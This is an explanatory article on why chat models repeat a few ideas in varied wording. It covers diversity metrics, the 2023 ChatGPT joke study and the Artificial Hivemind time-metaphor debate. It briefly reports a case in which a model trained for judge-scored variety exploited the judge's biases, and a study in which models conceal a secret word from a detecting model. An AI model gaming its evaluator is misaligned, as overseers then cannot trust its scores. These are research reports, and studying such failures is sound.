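# Repeated ideas behind varied wording in chat models prompted for diversity

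## How to tell a new idea from a new wording

Chat models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, tend to answer open-ended requests with a small number of ideas in varied wording. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke many times, each time in a fresh conversation. One reply was "Why did the bicycle fall over? Because it was two-tired." Another began "Why didn't the bicycle stand up by itself?" and had the same punch line. A reader would recognize the same pun in both, and Jentzsch and Kersting counted them as one joke, but a program that compares strings of characters would count two. Much of the disagreement about how repetitive chat models are, and about whether a better prompt fixes it, arises because some researchers count distinct wordings and others count distinct ideas.

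### Base models, chat models and mode collapse

A chat model begins as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given some opening text, the base model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random drawing, called sampling, is why one prompt can yield a different text each time. The software divides each token's raw score sᵢ by a setting called the temperature, τ, before it turns the scores into probabilities, so pᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ). The higher the temperature, the more even the probabilities, and the more often the software draws less likely tokens.

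Base models continue text but follow requests unreliably. Post-training turns them into chat models. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes the usual method. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes it towards outputs that human raters prefer.

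Somewhere along the way variety tends to shrink. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the base and chat versions of five small open models on 53 story prompts, with 50 stories per prompt, and found less diversity in the chat versions on every measure they applied within a prompt. For two of the models the developers had published the intermediate stages. There the largest drop came with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. (The measures compared word sequences and overall closeness of meaning. Nobody counted plots, so the result concerns how alike the texts were, which is not quite the same thing.)

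Researchers call this concentration on a few answers mode collapse, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, give the example of asking for a film to watch or a place to visit and getting variations on the same few suggestions. Concentration is fine when people want a single answer, as with "What is the capital of France?" Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, frame the problem as a comparison between the distribution a model produces and the one it should match. For jokes and stories, the second distribution is hard to specify because researchers have no correct one to refer to.

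Raising the temperature changes the text, but it may change the wording more than the ideas. Even the change in wording can be small. If one continuation has a probability of 98% and its only rival has 2%, the favourite still has about 93% at a temperature of 1.5. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* goes too far, however, in calling the setting useless after preference training. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, generated replies at a hundred temperatures and found that simple word-overlap measures tracked the temperature more closely than human ratings of diversity did. For completions of three-word prompts, the rank correlation with temperature was 0.91 for word overlap and 0.79 for human ratings. They concluded that temperature mostly alters form. Their models predate chat models, so the finding carries over only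 by analogy.

### Choosing what counts as an idea

Tevet and Berant separate form from content with an example in which someone arrives late and asks what happened in the first 20 minutes. "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" are three wordings of one answer, while "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?" are different answers. Variation in wording, notation, length or format is surface diversity, and variation in content is idea-level diversity. Tevet and Berant observe that it is easy to change the words and keep the content but almost impossible to change the content and keep the words. A set of replies with little surface diversity therefore has few ideas in it, but varied text doesn't show that the ideas vary.

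"The same idea" has no fixed meaning, so researchers have to define it for each task. The jokes show why this is difficult. ChatGPT repeatedly explained that the math book was sad because it had too many problems, and once told the same joke about a physics book. Whether the physics version is a new idea depends on whether researchers are counting puns or characters. Other replies featured a man who put his money in the freezer because he wanted cold hard cash, and a man who put his watch in the blender to make time fly. A later reply mixed up the two jokes, with a man who put his money in the blender to make time fly. It is debatable whether this is a third idea, and researchers who count it as one will be counting a mistake as variety.

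Published definitions of a new idea conflict. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues count two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with identical plots and different character names are not different. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) measure variety by the names themselves, so the same two stories would count as varied. Both rules are sensible for their purposes. In mathematics, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different when they differ in technique, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) instead uses the solutions people have posted for each competition problem as its reference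 list.

How finely ideas are categorized matters as much as what kind of categories are used. Deng and colleagues sort every product idea by industry context, psychological need and product form. These three dimensions have 28 categories in total, which can form up to 810 combinations. The same set of ideas will look far more varied when counted by combination than by category.

### The measures, and what rewording does to them

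The cheapest measures need no decision about ideas at all. Distinct-n is the share of word sequences of length n that are not repeats:

Distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences) ÷ (number of all n-word sequences)

*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), which introduced Distinct-2, divides by the number of words rather than word pairs, but this rarely matters much. The two wordings of the bicycle joke contain 22 word pairs, counting "two-tired" as two words. Of these, 17 are different, so Distinct-2 is 0.77. Most people would say that "Why did the chicken cross the road? To get to the other side" is a different joke from the version in which the chicken crosses the playground to get to the other *slide*. But the two share nearly all their words, so their Distinct-2 is 15/24, or 0.63, which is lower than the score for one joke worded two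 ways.

Larger tests give similar results. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) took sets of four sentences and swapped in paraphrases until three of the four had the same content. Distinct-4 fell from 93.0 to 89.9 on a scale of 100. Shuffling the words at random, which produces gibberish, raised it to 99.9. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), scores based on word sequences came close to their maximum for sets of replies that an LLM judge (a language model used for grading) placed only at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) notes that the ratio also falls as the pool of replies grows, so comparing 50 model replies with three human ones would show a gap simply because the pools differ in size.

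Embedding similarity tries to get at meaning. A separate model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures closeness, with 1 for the same direction. For n replies with vectors v₁ to vₙ, the mean similarity is:

S = (sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i < j) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

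Many papers report the distance, 1 − S, as a diversity score. In Zhang, Peng and Bollegala's paraphrase test, the embedding-based score fell from 26.8 to 17.5, so it reflects the loss of content that Distinct-4 mostly misses. But an average can hide pairs of paraphrases. When the set held two sentences and a paraphrase of each, the average fell only to 20.0, while a score based on each sentence's nearest neighbour fell from 20.1 to 3.1. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) reports a nearest-neighbour distance alongside the mean to catch such local redundancy.

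Embedding similarity still depends partly on wording. Deng and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.37 between two human suggestions that both amounted to eating more fruit. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. This kind of error overstates the diversity of human ideas and understates that of models' ideas. The choice of embedding model can also determine the result. With a meaning-based model, *emb-diversity* (2026) measured nearly the same average distance among human essays (0.825) as among essays by language models (0.824). With a style-based model, the distances were 0.348 for human essays and 0.089 for model essays. Researchers also disagree about how much similarity should count as convergence, as they did over metaphors about time.

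Labeling each reply by its idea makes three more measures possible. If idea i appears cᵢ times among N replies, its share is pᵢ = cᵢ/N.

- Share of the commonest idea: the largest pᵢ.
- Effective number of ideas: exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. A value of 3 means as much variety as three equally common ideas.
- Collision probability: Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1)), the chance that two replies drawn at random carry the same idea.

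The last formula comes from drawing two replies without replacement. The first has idea i with probability cᵢ/N, and the second then has it with probability (cᵢ − 1)/(N − 1). The formula multiplies these probabilities and sums the products over all ideas. Mozo Quesada and colleagues use this formula for names. If the labels are right, rewording a reply changes none of the three values.

### Ten replies, three jokes

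Suppose a chat model tells ten jokes, no two in the same words. Eight are versions of the bicycle pun, one is a tomato joke and one is a scarecrow joke, so the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, and its exponential is about 1.9. The collision probability is 0.62, because 8 × 7 = 56 of the 90 ordered pairs contain two bicycle puns. The table compares these figures with a count of exact wordings and with a second imaginary batch in which two jokes appear five times each.

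| What the researcher counts | Groups | Share of commonest | Effective number | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten replies, by exact wording | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 |
| The ten replies, by joke | 3 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 0.62 |
| Another batch: two jokes, five times each | 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.44 |

By wording, the model looks perfectly varied. By joke, a user who asks twice will hear the bicycle again more often than not.

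No single figure is enough to describe a batch. The last two rows have almost equal effective numbers, but one batch has a dominant idea and two rare ones, while the other is evenly split. For this reason, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) read the effective number together with the top share in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*

An ideal embedding model would give every same-joke pair a similarity of 1 and every other pair 0. Of the 45 pairs in the example, 28 are bicycle pairs, so the mean similarity would be 28/45, the same 0.62. Real embeddings put every pair somewhere in between, so a raw average means little without a baseline for comparison.

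### Who assigns the labels

The figures in that example depend on how the ten replies were sorted into three jokes. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two sorting errors: splitting one answer into several groups, and merging different answers into one. Small errors can change the figures considerably. If a labeller splits the eight bicycle jokes into "fell over" (five) and "could not stand" (three), the effective number rises from 1.9 to 3.2 and the collision probability drops from 0.62 to 0.29. If the labeller groups the tomato joke with the bicycle jokes, the figures become 1.4 and 0.80.

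Human judgment is the usual reference for telling new ideas from new wordings, though it is less reliable than "reference" suggests. Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to write five different responses to a prompt, and then to rephrase one of them five ways. Other workers' ratings separated the two kinds of set better than any automatic measure did. For story endings, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the kind of set, against 0.77 for the best embedding measure and 0.57 for Distinct-n. In pilot runs, however, raters marked down varied but badly written sets and struggled with sets of more than ten. Raters also agree only moderately with each other. In the study by Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, five linguistically trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing every pair of replies also takes much more work as the number of replies grows,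 since ten replies make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500.

Automatic clustering takes little effort. Typically, a program embeds the replies and groups the ones that lie close together. The texts don't determine how many groups there should be, and different methods give very different numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three methods on the same metaphors for twelve topics. One found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17, and the third 4 to 23. A cluster is also only a dense region in the embedding space, which may or may not correspond to an idea.

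Another method is to train a classifier on pairs of responses that people have labelled. The one in *NoveltyBench* matched human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs. But grouping eight versions of the same bicycle joke together takes seven correct comparisons in a row. If errors are independent, a classifier with 79% accuracy would manage this about one time in five. The rest of the time, it would count the same joke more than once.

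Pairwise labels can also be inconsistent. Reply A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, while A and C have little in common. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) links every matching pair and treats each connected chain as one group. This guarantees consistent groups, but a long chain can merge replies that are not alike.

Most recent work uses an LLM judge to tell new ideas from new wording. *MemBubble* (2026) gives its judge a numbered batch of replies and the *NoveltyBench* definition of difference, and asks it to group the replies. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has its judge compare summaries of research proposals slot by slot, with slots such as problem, motivation and approach. On most slots, the judge agreed with the human majority at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

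Lee and colleagues provide the most informative check. Two annotators labelled each of 80 pairs of mathematical solutions and agreed on 64. The authors settled the other 16. The judge matched 85% of the final labels and missed only two of the 64 clear pairs, which implies that it missed ten of the 16 disputed ones. Sixteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is plausible. A judge that is excellent on easy cases may be of little help with cases like the physics-book jokes, where the count is most in doubt. Lee and colleagues did repeat the work with a judge from another company, and their conclusions held.

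Model judges have biases that people lack. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second set 87% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. They switched to scoring each set separately and averaging five runs, and the judge then agreed with human annotators on about 81% of decisions. Judges also make poor training targets. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for variety as scored by a judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's biases and did not broaden its methods.

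### Lost or suppressed

Even a perfect count of a model's ideas doesn't show why one is missing. A chat model that never tells a certain joke may have lost the capability, so that no prompt brings the joke out in usable form. Or the capability may be suppressed, meaning that it still exists but rarely appears under ordinary prompts. Small samples can't distinguish the two, since a joke with a 1% chance per reply will be absent from ten replies about nine times in ten. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because a model can describe a distribution correctly without reproducing it. Hu and colleagues describe models that can correctly report a coin's 70% chance of heads but simulate tosses with probabilities that don't match it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that uncommon metaphors already appear under the plain prompt, so at least one model in their pool can produce them, but they did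 not test whether each model can. To distinguish loss from suppression, researchers would need to change the prompt, the sampling or the model itself and check whether the missing ideas return.

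## Jokes: a thousand requests and 25 jokes

While trying out ChatGPT, Jentzsch and Kersting noticed that the same jokes kept coming back and were suspiciously well made. They guessed that the system was reproducing jokes from its training data, or even picking them from a hard-coded list. To find out, they asked the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, then about two months old, for a joke a thousand times between 22 and 31 January 2023. OpenAI had no programming interface for it yet, so they used software that entered requests through the public website, at no more than 74 an hour. The software opened an empty conversation for each request, so every request was a separate draw and the model couldn't see which jokes it had already told.

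The thousand requests used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke." One of them, "do you know any good jokes?", drew several jokes at once, so the total came to 1,008 jokes.

### From 1,008 jokes to 25

Removing exact duplicates left 348 texts, about one for every three jokes. The scarecrow joke still counted twice if ChatGPT introduced it once with "Sure, here's a joke for you" and once with "How about this one". When Jentzsch and Kersting also removed the opening phrases and small formatting differences, such as extra line breaks, 128 texts remained. The other 220 had differed from these only in their opening phrases or formatting.

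The last step was a matter of judgment. They grouped texts that made the same pun in different words, as with the two bicycle jokes. The joke about the sad math book, for instance, came up 92 times in one wording and 121 times in all. The 25 most frequent jokes covered 917 of the 1,008, or 91%. (The paper's figures disagree slightly. It also gives 909, and the counts in its appendix add up to 920. All of them are above 90%.)

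ChatGPT told more than 25 different jokes, but at most 128. The 25 most common jokes cover about nine-tenths of the replies, while the figures 348 and 128 describe all of them. Roughly half of the remaining replies were altered versions of those top jokes, such as one with a duck in place of the chicken.

The 25 jokes were also far from equally common. The most common, about a scarecrow who was outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times. A tomato that saw the salad dressing appeared 122 times, the math book 121, and the atoms that "make up everything" 119. These four account for 502 jokes, almost exactly half, while an alligator in a vest (an investigator) appeared only five times. The appendix counts give an effective number of about 15 jokes if the leftovers are ignored, and about 23 if every leftover was a different joke. Two people who each asked once would have heard the same joke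 about one time in 11 in the first case (a collision probability of 0.09) and one time in 13 in the second (0.08). Both rates are lower than "25 jokes in a thousand requests" may suggest, but ten requests would still produce three or four matching pairs on average.

Jentzsch and Kersting took the uneven counts as evidence against a hard-coded list, since random picks from a list should come out roughly even. But this rules out only a list in which every joke is equally likely to be picked. They also found all 25 jokes, word for word, with an ordinary internet search, so the model hadn't invented them. They suspected that it had memorized the jokes it repeated most during post-training, perhaps at the human-feedback stage, but couldn't check this without access to the model or its training data.

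The count depends on how the jokes are grouped. The list has separate entries for a chicken that crosses the road, one that crosses the playground and one that goes to a séance to talk to the other side. It also has a cookie, a banana and a computer that go to the doctor, and the computer appears twice, with different punch lines. Grouping by set-up would combine the doctor jokes into one entry with 124 appearances, second only to the scarecrow joke. Grouping by punch line seems better for jokes, but it hides how much the 25 have in common. Nearly all are puns (the chicken that crosses the road is an exception), and all but one of the 1,008 replies consisted of a question and an answer.

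### What changing the prompt did

Apart from the wording that produced several jokes at once, Jentzsch and Kersting noticed no difference between the ten prompts. They didn't publish separate counts for each prompt, so they could have missed a small effect. All ten prompts make the same request with varying politeness, so the result is good evidence that rephrasing a request for "a joke" won't produce new jokes, but it can't be extended to prompts that ask for something else.

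Naming a topic did change the jokes. Outside the main count, Jentzsch and Kersting asked for a joke about cats and got one about a cat that put its paw in the air to catch a snowflake. The joke may be new, but it has no pun. A request about physics students produced one about a student who broke up with a lab partner because "there was no chemistry", probably adapted from an existing joke about two teachers. Repeated requests about machine learning gave different jokes, including one about a pessimistic algorithm with a negative bias and one about a neural network in therapy for overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). All of these jokes kept the question-and-answer form. Jentzsch and Kersting judged that the jokes got weaker as the topics moved away from familiar material.

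These were a few hand-picked examples, and nobody counted how many topic jokes were new or how many worked. But they do show that the model could produce jokes outside its usual 25 when the prompt ruled those out. It may have lacked the ability to make *good* new jokes, which is a different problem from repetition. In a separate test, Jentzsch and Kersting removed the pun from jokes but kept their form and silly subject. ChatGPT still classified somewhat under half of the results as jokes, which also suggests that it had learned the form of jokes better than what makes them funny.

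### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one version of one early chat model over ten days, and only generic requests, not specific ones such as a joke to open a speech to dentists. The grouping is also hard to assess, because Jentzsch and Kersting don't report whether a second person would have sorted the jokes the same way. This hardly matters for the top jokes, most of which recurred in nearly identical words, but it matters more for the rest.

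A bigger gap is that the experiment didn't compare ChatGPT with people. Jentzsch and Kersting remark that people mostly retell jokes they have heard. Because each conversation started empty, the fair comparison would be to ask a thousand people for one joke each, rather than one comedian a thousand times. Those people would surely repeat some classics, but we don't know whether their most common joke would reach 14%, as the scarecrow joke did. Researchers have compared models with people on other creative tasks, such as product ideas, but apparently not on this one. The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT repeated itself a great deal, but not that it did so more than people would.

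Later papers have not always kept to these limits. *Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (2025) cites the experiment as showing that "GPT-3 is very limited in generating jokes." The model was a GPT-3.5 chat model, though the confusion is understandable because Jentzsch and Kersting call it "GPT3-based" in their abstract. More seriously, the citation treats a finding about which jokes the model usually told as a finding about which jokes it could tell, even though Jentzsch and Kersting got other jokes from it when they prompted it with topics.

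### The classics in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the thousand requests on a current model. Smaller tests suggest that the old favourites survived several generations of models. In January 2024, according to *The Last Laugh*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4 answered a request for the single funniest joke it could create with the atoms, and GPT-3.5 answered with the scarecrow. A 2025 post, *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, describes the same request, "Tell me a funny joke", put to o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. All three told the atoms joke. The poster then asked each model for five more, and only one joke appeared on more than one list. One request reveals a model's favourite, and the favourites may coincide even when the rest of the repertoire doesn't. (Verbalized sampling, a prompt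 that asks for several answers in one reply with a probability for each, also gets past the favourite.)

The closest thing to a replication is a by-product of research on secrecy. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and asked for a piece of writing. A second model then tried to identify the word from the text. The prompt for short jokes was "Write a joke. Just write the joke, nothing else", and the temperature was 1. Claude Opus 4.6 told the atoms joke for 11 of the 15 secret words. For the other four, it told a joke about a library visitor who asks for books on paranoia and learns that they are right behind him. It told the library joke all 15 times when it had no secret word and the instructions said only that it was a creative writer.

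The table sets these results beside the 2023 counts and a small example from a fine-tuning paper described below.

| Model and request | Jokes | Different jokes | Share of commonest | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, January 2023, ten wordings | 1,008 | more than 25 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, "creative writer" | 15 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 15 secret words | 15 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
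| Mistral-12B after fine-tuning | 10 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

On these figures, the 2026 model was far more repetitive than the 2023 one. Fifteen replies is a small sample, but if the model told the library joke 80% of the time, the chance of getting it 15 times in a row would be only about 4%. The comparison is imperfect because Holtzman and West used one wording and their own system instructions. Those instructions clearly mattered, because adding a secret word changed the most common joke from the library one to the atoms one, though most of the repetition remained.

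Holtzman and West say that several other models also had stock jokes, but they give counts only for Opus. Their main measure can't show how often the other models repeated themselves. The second model did little better than chance at matching short jokes to secret words, which would happen whether a model repeated the same jokes or told a different, unrelated one every time. The prompt did affect longer jokes. When Holtzman and West asked for three or four paragraphs of set-up, the second model picked the right text 72% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70% for DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 50% for guessing. The secret word could influence the choices of setting and character that a longer joke requires. It is unknown whether the punch lines also varied.

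### Training and personas

In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-12B, a base model, on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with example answers. They print ten of the fine-tuned model's replies to "Tell me a funny joke." Four are the chicken at the séance, three are the atoms, and one is the chicken in the playground, so eight of the ten were already on the 2023 list. This model had no training on human preferences, which means that a model can repeat the classic jokes without it. The paper doesn't include the base model's jokes, however, so the example can't show how much of the repetition the fine-tuning added.

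They also trained a version with a modified objective, which gives more weight to words the model predicts poorly and discourages overconfidence. Its jokes are much more varied, though the séance and the atoms still appear. Some aren't really jokes, such as "Why do fire fighters fight? Because they have nine lives." On the wider set of prompts in *NoveltyBench*, the modified training raised the average number of different answers from 6.6 to 8.2 out of ten, with almost no change in rated usefulness, so the added variety isn't all nonsense. The ten jokes are a single example selected for the paper, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

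Giving the model a character to play is another way to vary the prompt. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, had simulated characters tell jokes. Some characters had only a name, some had invented childhood memories, and some came from a dataset based on US demographics. With most of these standard methods, different characters often told jokes about the same few subjects: skeletons, atoms, a snail that walks into a car dealership, and someone called "Old man Hemlock".

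Paglieri and colleagues' own method did better. A program repeatedly rewrote the code that generates characters and kept the versions whose characters differed most in their answers to questionnaires. Many of the best versions described characters in the first person, with beliefs, everyday rules for making decisions and examples of how they behave. These characters' jokes ranged more widely, from a dry remark about an inept politician to a comparison of recession talk with "arguing over the brand of life raft on the Titanic". The improvement carried over to jokes even though the program had never optimized for them. But Paglieri and colleagues measured it with embeddings and a two-dimensional map of them, and didn't count distinct jokes. Embeddings also reflect style, as the researchers acknowledge, so characters with strong voices would spread out on such a map even if they shared some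 punch lines. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

Classic jokes are harder to use when the prompt supplies specific material. In *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), three models wrote jokes about a headline on the EU's botched attempt to regulate AI. GPT-5 wrote about a website that makes visitors prove they aren't robots and lets in only the robot. In Gemini 3 Pro's joke, cookie banners hold up killer robots, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's joke suggests that an algorithm wrote the whole plan as a joke. None of these is a stock joke, though two of the three rely on the annoyances of using websites. With only one joke per model for each headline, we can't tell whether GPT-5 would reuse the robot idea if asked again.

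In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's behaviour and test results, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview produces "decent and seemingly novel" puns even without a supplied topic, while its Opus models largely recycle puns from the internet. One of the new puns is about a cartographer whose marriage failed because of "too much projection", and another is about a philosopher who is "Kierke-guarding his options". The puns may well be new, but both introduce a profession and then play on its vocabulary, so a researcher counting joke formats would group them together.

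## Metaphors about time: more varied text, no clear gain in ideas

Chat models asked for a metaphor about time usually answer that time is a river. They favour this answer far more strongly than ChatGPT favoured the scarecrow joke in 2023. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made it the best-known example of repetition in language models and argued that models from different companies repeat one another as well as themselves. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence. They agreed that the river metaphor is the usual answer, but disputed how the original study had measured repetition and its conclusion about the remedy.

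### The Artificial Hivemind study

To get requests that people really make, Jiang and colleagues started with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They kept short English requests and used GPT-4o to pick out the open-ended ones, which have no single right answer. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has about 26,000 requests, more than half of which ask for creative writing. They tested over 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail, with 50 replies from each model to each request.

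The study measured repetition with embedding similarity. Each set contained one model's replies to one request, and in 79% of the sets examined, the average similarity was above 0.8. Replies to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. To test whether models also resembled each other, the study pooled the 1,250 replies to a request and counted how many models had written the 50 replies most similar to one another. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 should come from one model. On average, they came from about eight.

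Jiang and colleagues' paper became famous for the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time." They plotted the 1,250 replies on a two-dimensional map and reported "just two primary clusters", a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a sampling method whose designers presented it as a way to get more diverse text. Even then, 81% of pairs of replies had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8. They concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", so that users wouldn't have to do anything themselves.

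The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The selection committee wrote that the effect "raises serious concerns about long-term risks to human creativity". The technology site The Decoder wrote that models "converge on the same concepts, sometimes down to identical phrasing".

### One river and very few weavers

The two clusters came from the map, which keeps only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 of the original replies, from 43 of the models, and found that those directions accounted for only about 18% of the variation. They also collected 750 new replies from 15 mostly newer models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

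Clustering programs run on the full embeddings usually found more than two groups, but the number depended on the settings and sample size, which weakens this evidence. At the main settings, the three methods found 42, five and four clusters in the original replies, while coarser settings produced exactly two. When the researchers drew smaller samples to match the size of their own pool, two of the three methods found between one and three clusters.

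The labels are more convincing. Literary scholars call the thing that a metaphor compares its subject to the *vehicle*, so in "time is a river" the vehicle is the river. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, which had written none of the replies, read each one and list its vehicles. A second copy of the model, which saw only the text, relabelled 100 replies from each pool and agreed on whether a river was present in 100 and 98 of them. (People labelled only 15 replies, as worked examples, but a river is hard to miss.)

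| Vehicle | Original replies (2,150) | New replies (750) | New replies with a single metaphor (617) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| Sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| Effective number of vehicles | 7.1 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

A reply that contains several metaphors can count towards more than one row in the first two columns. Neither pool has a second large cluster, and weaving isn't the second most common vehicle. By describing two clusters, the original description overstated the variety of the models' ideas.

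The effective numbers of 6 and 7 look much better than that, but they depend heavily on replies that list several metaphors. In the new pool, 132 replies offered the user such a list. Three Gemini models wrote about 125 of these, and the five OpenAI models wrote none. Of the 37 vehicles in the pool, 26 appeared only in these lists. Among the original replies, one model that answered with brainstorming lists supplied more than a third of all the vehicles counted. Without that model, the effective number for the original pool drops from 7.1 to about 2.

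How to count a reply that lists several metaphors depends on what we want to know. A user who gets a list also sees time compared to a thief and a sculptor, and some prompts ask for several answers at once for this reason. But a user who wants one metaphor, and gets one, will nearly always get the river. The collision probability for single-metaphor replies is about 0.73, compared with under 0.1 for ChatGPT's jokes. If two people each ask a randomly chosen model from this pool for one metaphor, they will usually get the same one.

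Only 45 of the 132 menus *began* with the river, and 42 began with the sculptor. A favourite can therefore be less dominant in one form of reply than in another. This doesn't prove that listing changes which metaphor comes first, because the models that write menus may have different favourites.

It is also debatable whether every river metaphor expresses the same idea. Some replies say that no moment can be kept, and others make a different point about the current. In the new pool, the labeller recorded 49 distinct claims made with the river, with an effective number of about 15. There is therefore more variety if we count arguments about time and not just images for it, though most readers would probably still feel they had seen the metaphor before.

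Time was a convenient topic for the original argument because replies about it repeat one idea more than replies on most other topics do. Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen eleven other topics in advance, and also had the labeller sort a sample of replies on each topic by core idea. The most common idea accounted for 72% of the replies about change, 68% of those about time and 63% of those about the Internet. For the other nine topics it accounted for 42% or less, down to 23% for nature. The average was 39%, which is still a lot of repetition, but generalizing from time would suggest nearly twice as much.

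### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with the scores of pairs of replies to different requests. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Almost any two replies to the same request will be more similar than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

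A better baseline would be the similarity between two replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated this in two ways from the original replies. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 sorted the replies by their core idea. For 50 requests, a clustering program grouped the replies' embeddings. The second method is somewhat circular because the same embeddings define the groups and measure the similarity, but the two methods gave close results.

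| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | under 1% | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, same model, min-p sampling | not reported | 81% | 61% |

So a similarity of 0.7 is almost no help in telling whether two replies share an idea, and even 0.8 is fairly common for replies that don't. The right threshold also varies by request. When a model sorted the replies by idea, the typical similarity between replies with different ideas ranged from 0.33 for one request to 0.81 for another. A random same-idea pair has a higher similarity than a random different-idea pair only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

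Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 in similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so the topic alone can't account for all of the similarity. But the size of this gap is hard to interpret because the original figure compares replies by one model, whereas the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models, and most of them presumably combine replies from two different models. A model's own habits of length and phrasing could therefore account for some of the gap. Schaeffer and colleagues tested for such habits with replies to unrelated requests and found almost nothing, but they acknowledge that style might matter more when the topic is the same.

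An average of 0.8 could also come from 50 mild variations on one theme, or from 40 nearly identical river metaphors and ten other metaphors. The new replies averaged 0.805 within each model across the twelve topics, in line with the original study, so newer models had not become more varied on this measure.

The finding that the 50 most similar replies came from eight models has a related problem. Jiang and colleagues compared eight with one, the number expected if each model's replies formed a separate cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the number expected if model identity made no difference. Each of the 25 models would then have about a 12.5% chance of being absent from a random draw of 50 replies out of 1,250, so the draw would contain 25 × 0.875, or about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, which suggests that the models remain fairly distinguishable. However, the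 50 most similar replies aren't a random draw, and nobody knows what number 25 independent writers would produce.

### The missing human answers

Infinity-Chat includes 31,250 human judgments, but they are all ratings of models' replies. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask anyone to write a metaphor. The Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, guessed in its own announcement that ten people asked for a metaphor about time "might" give ten unique responses.

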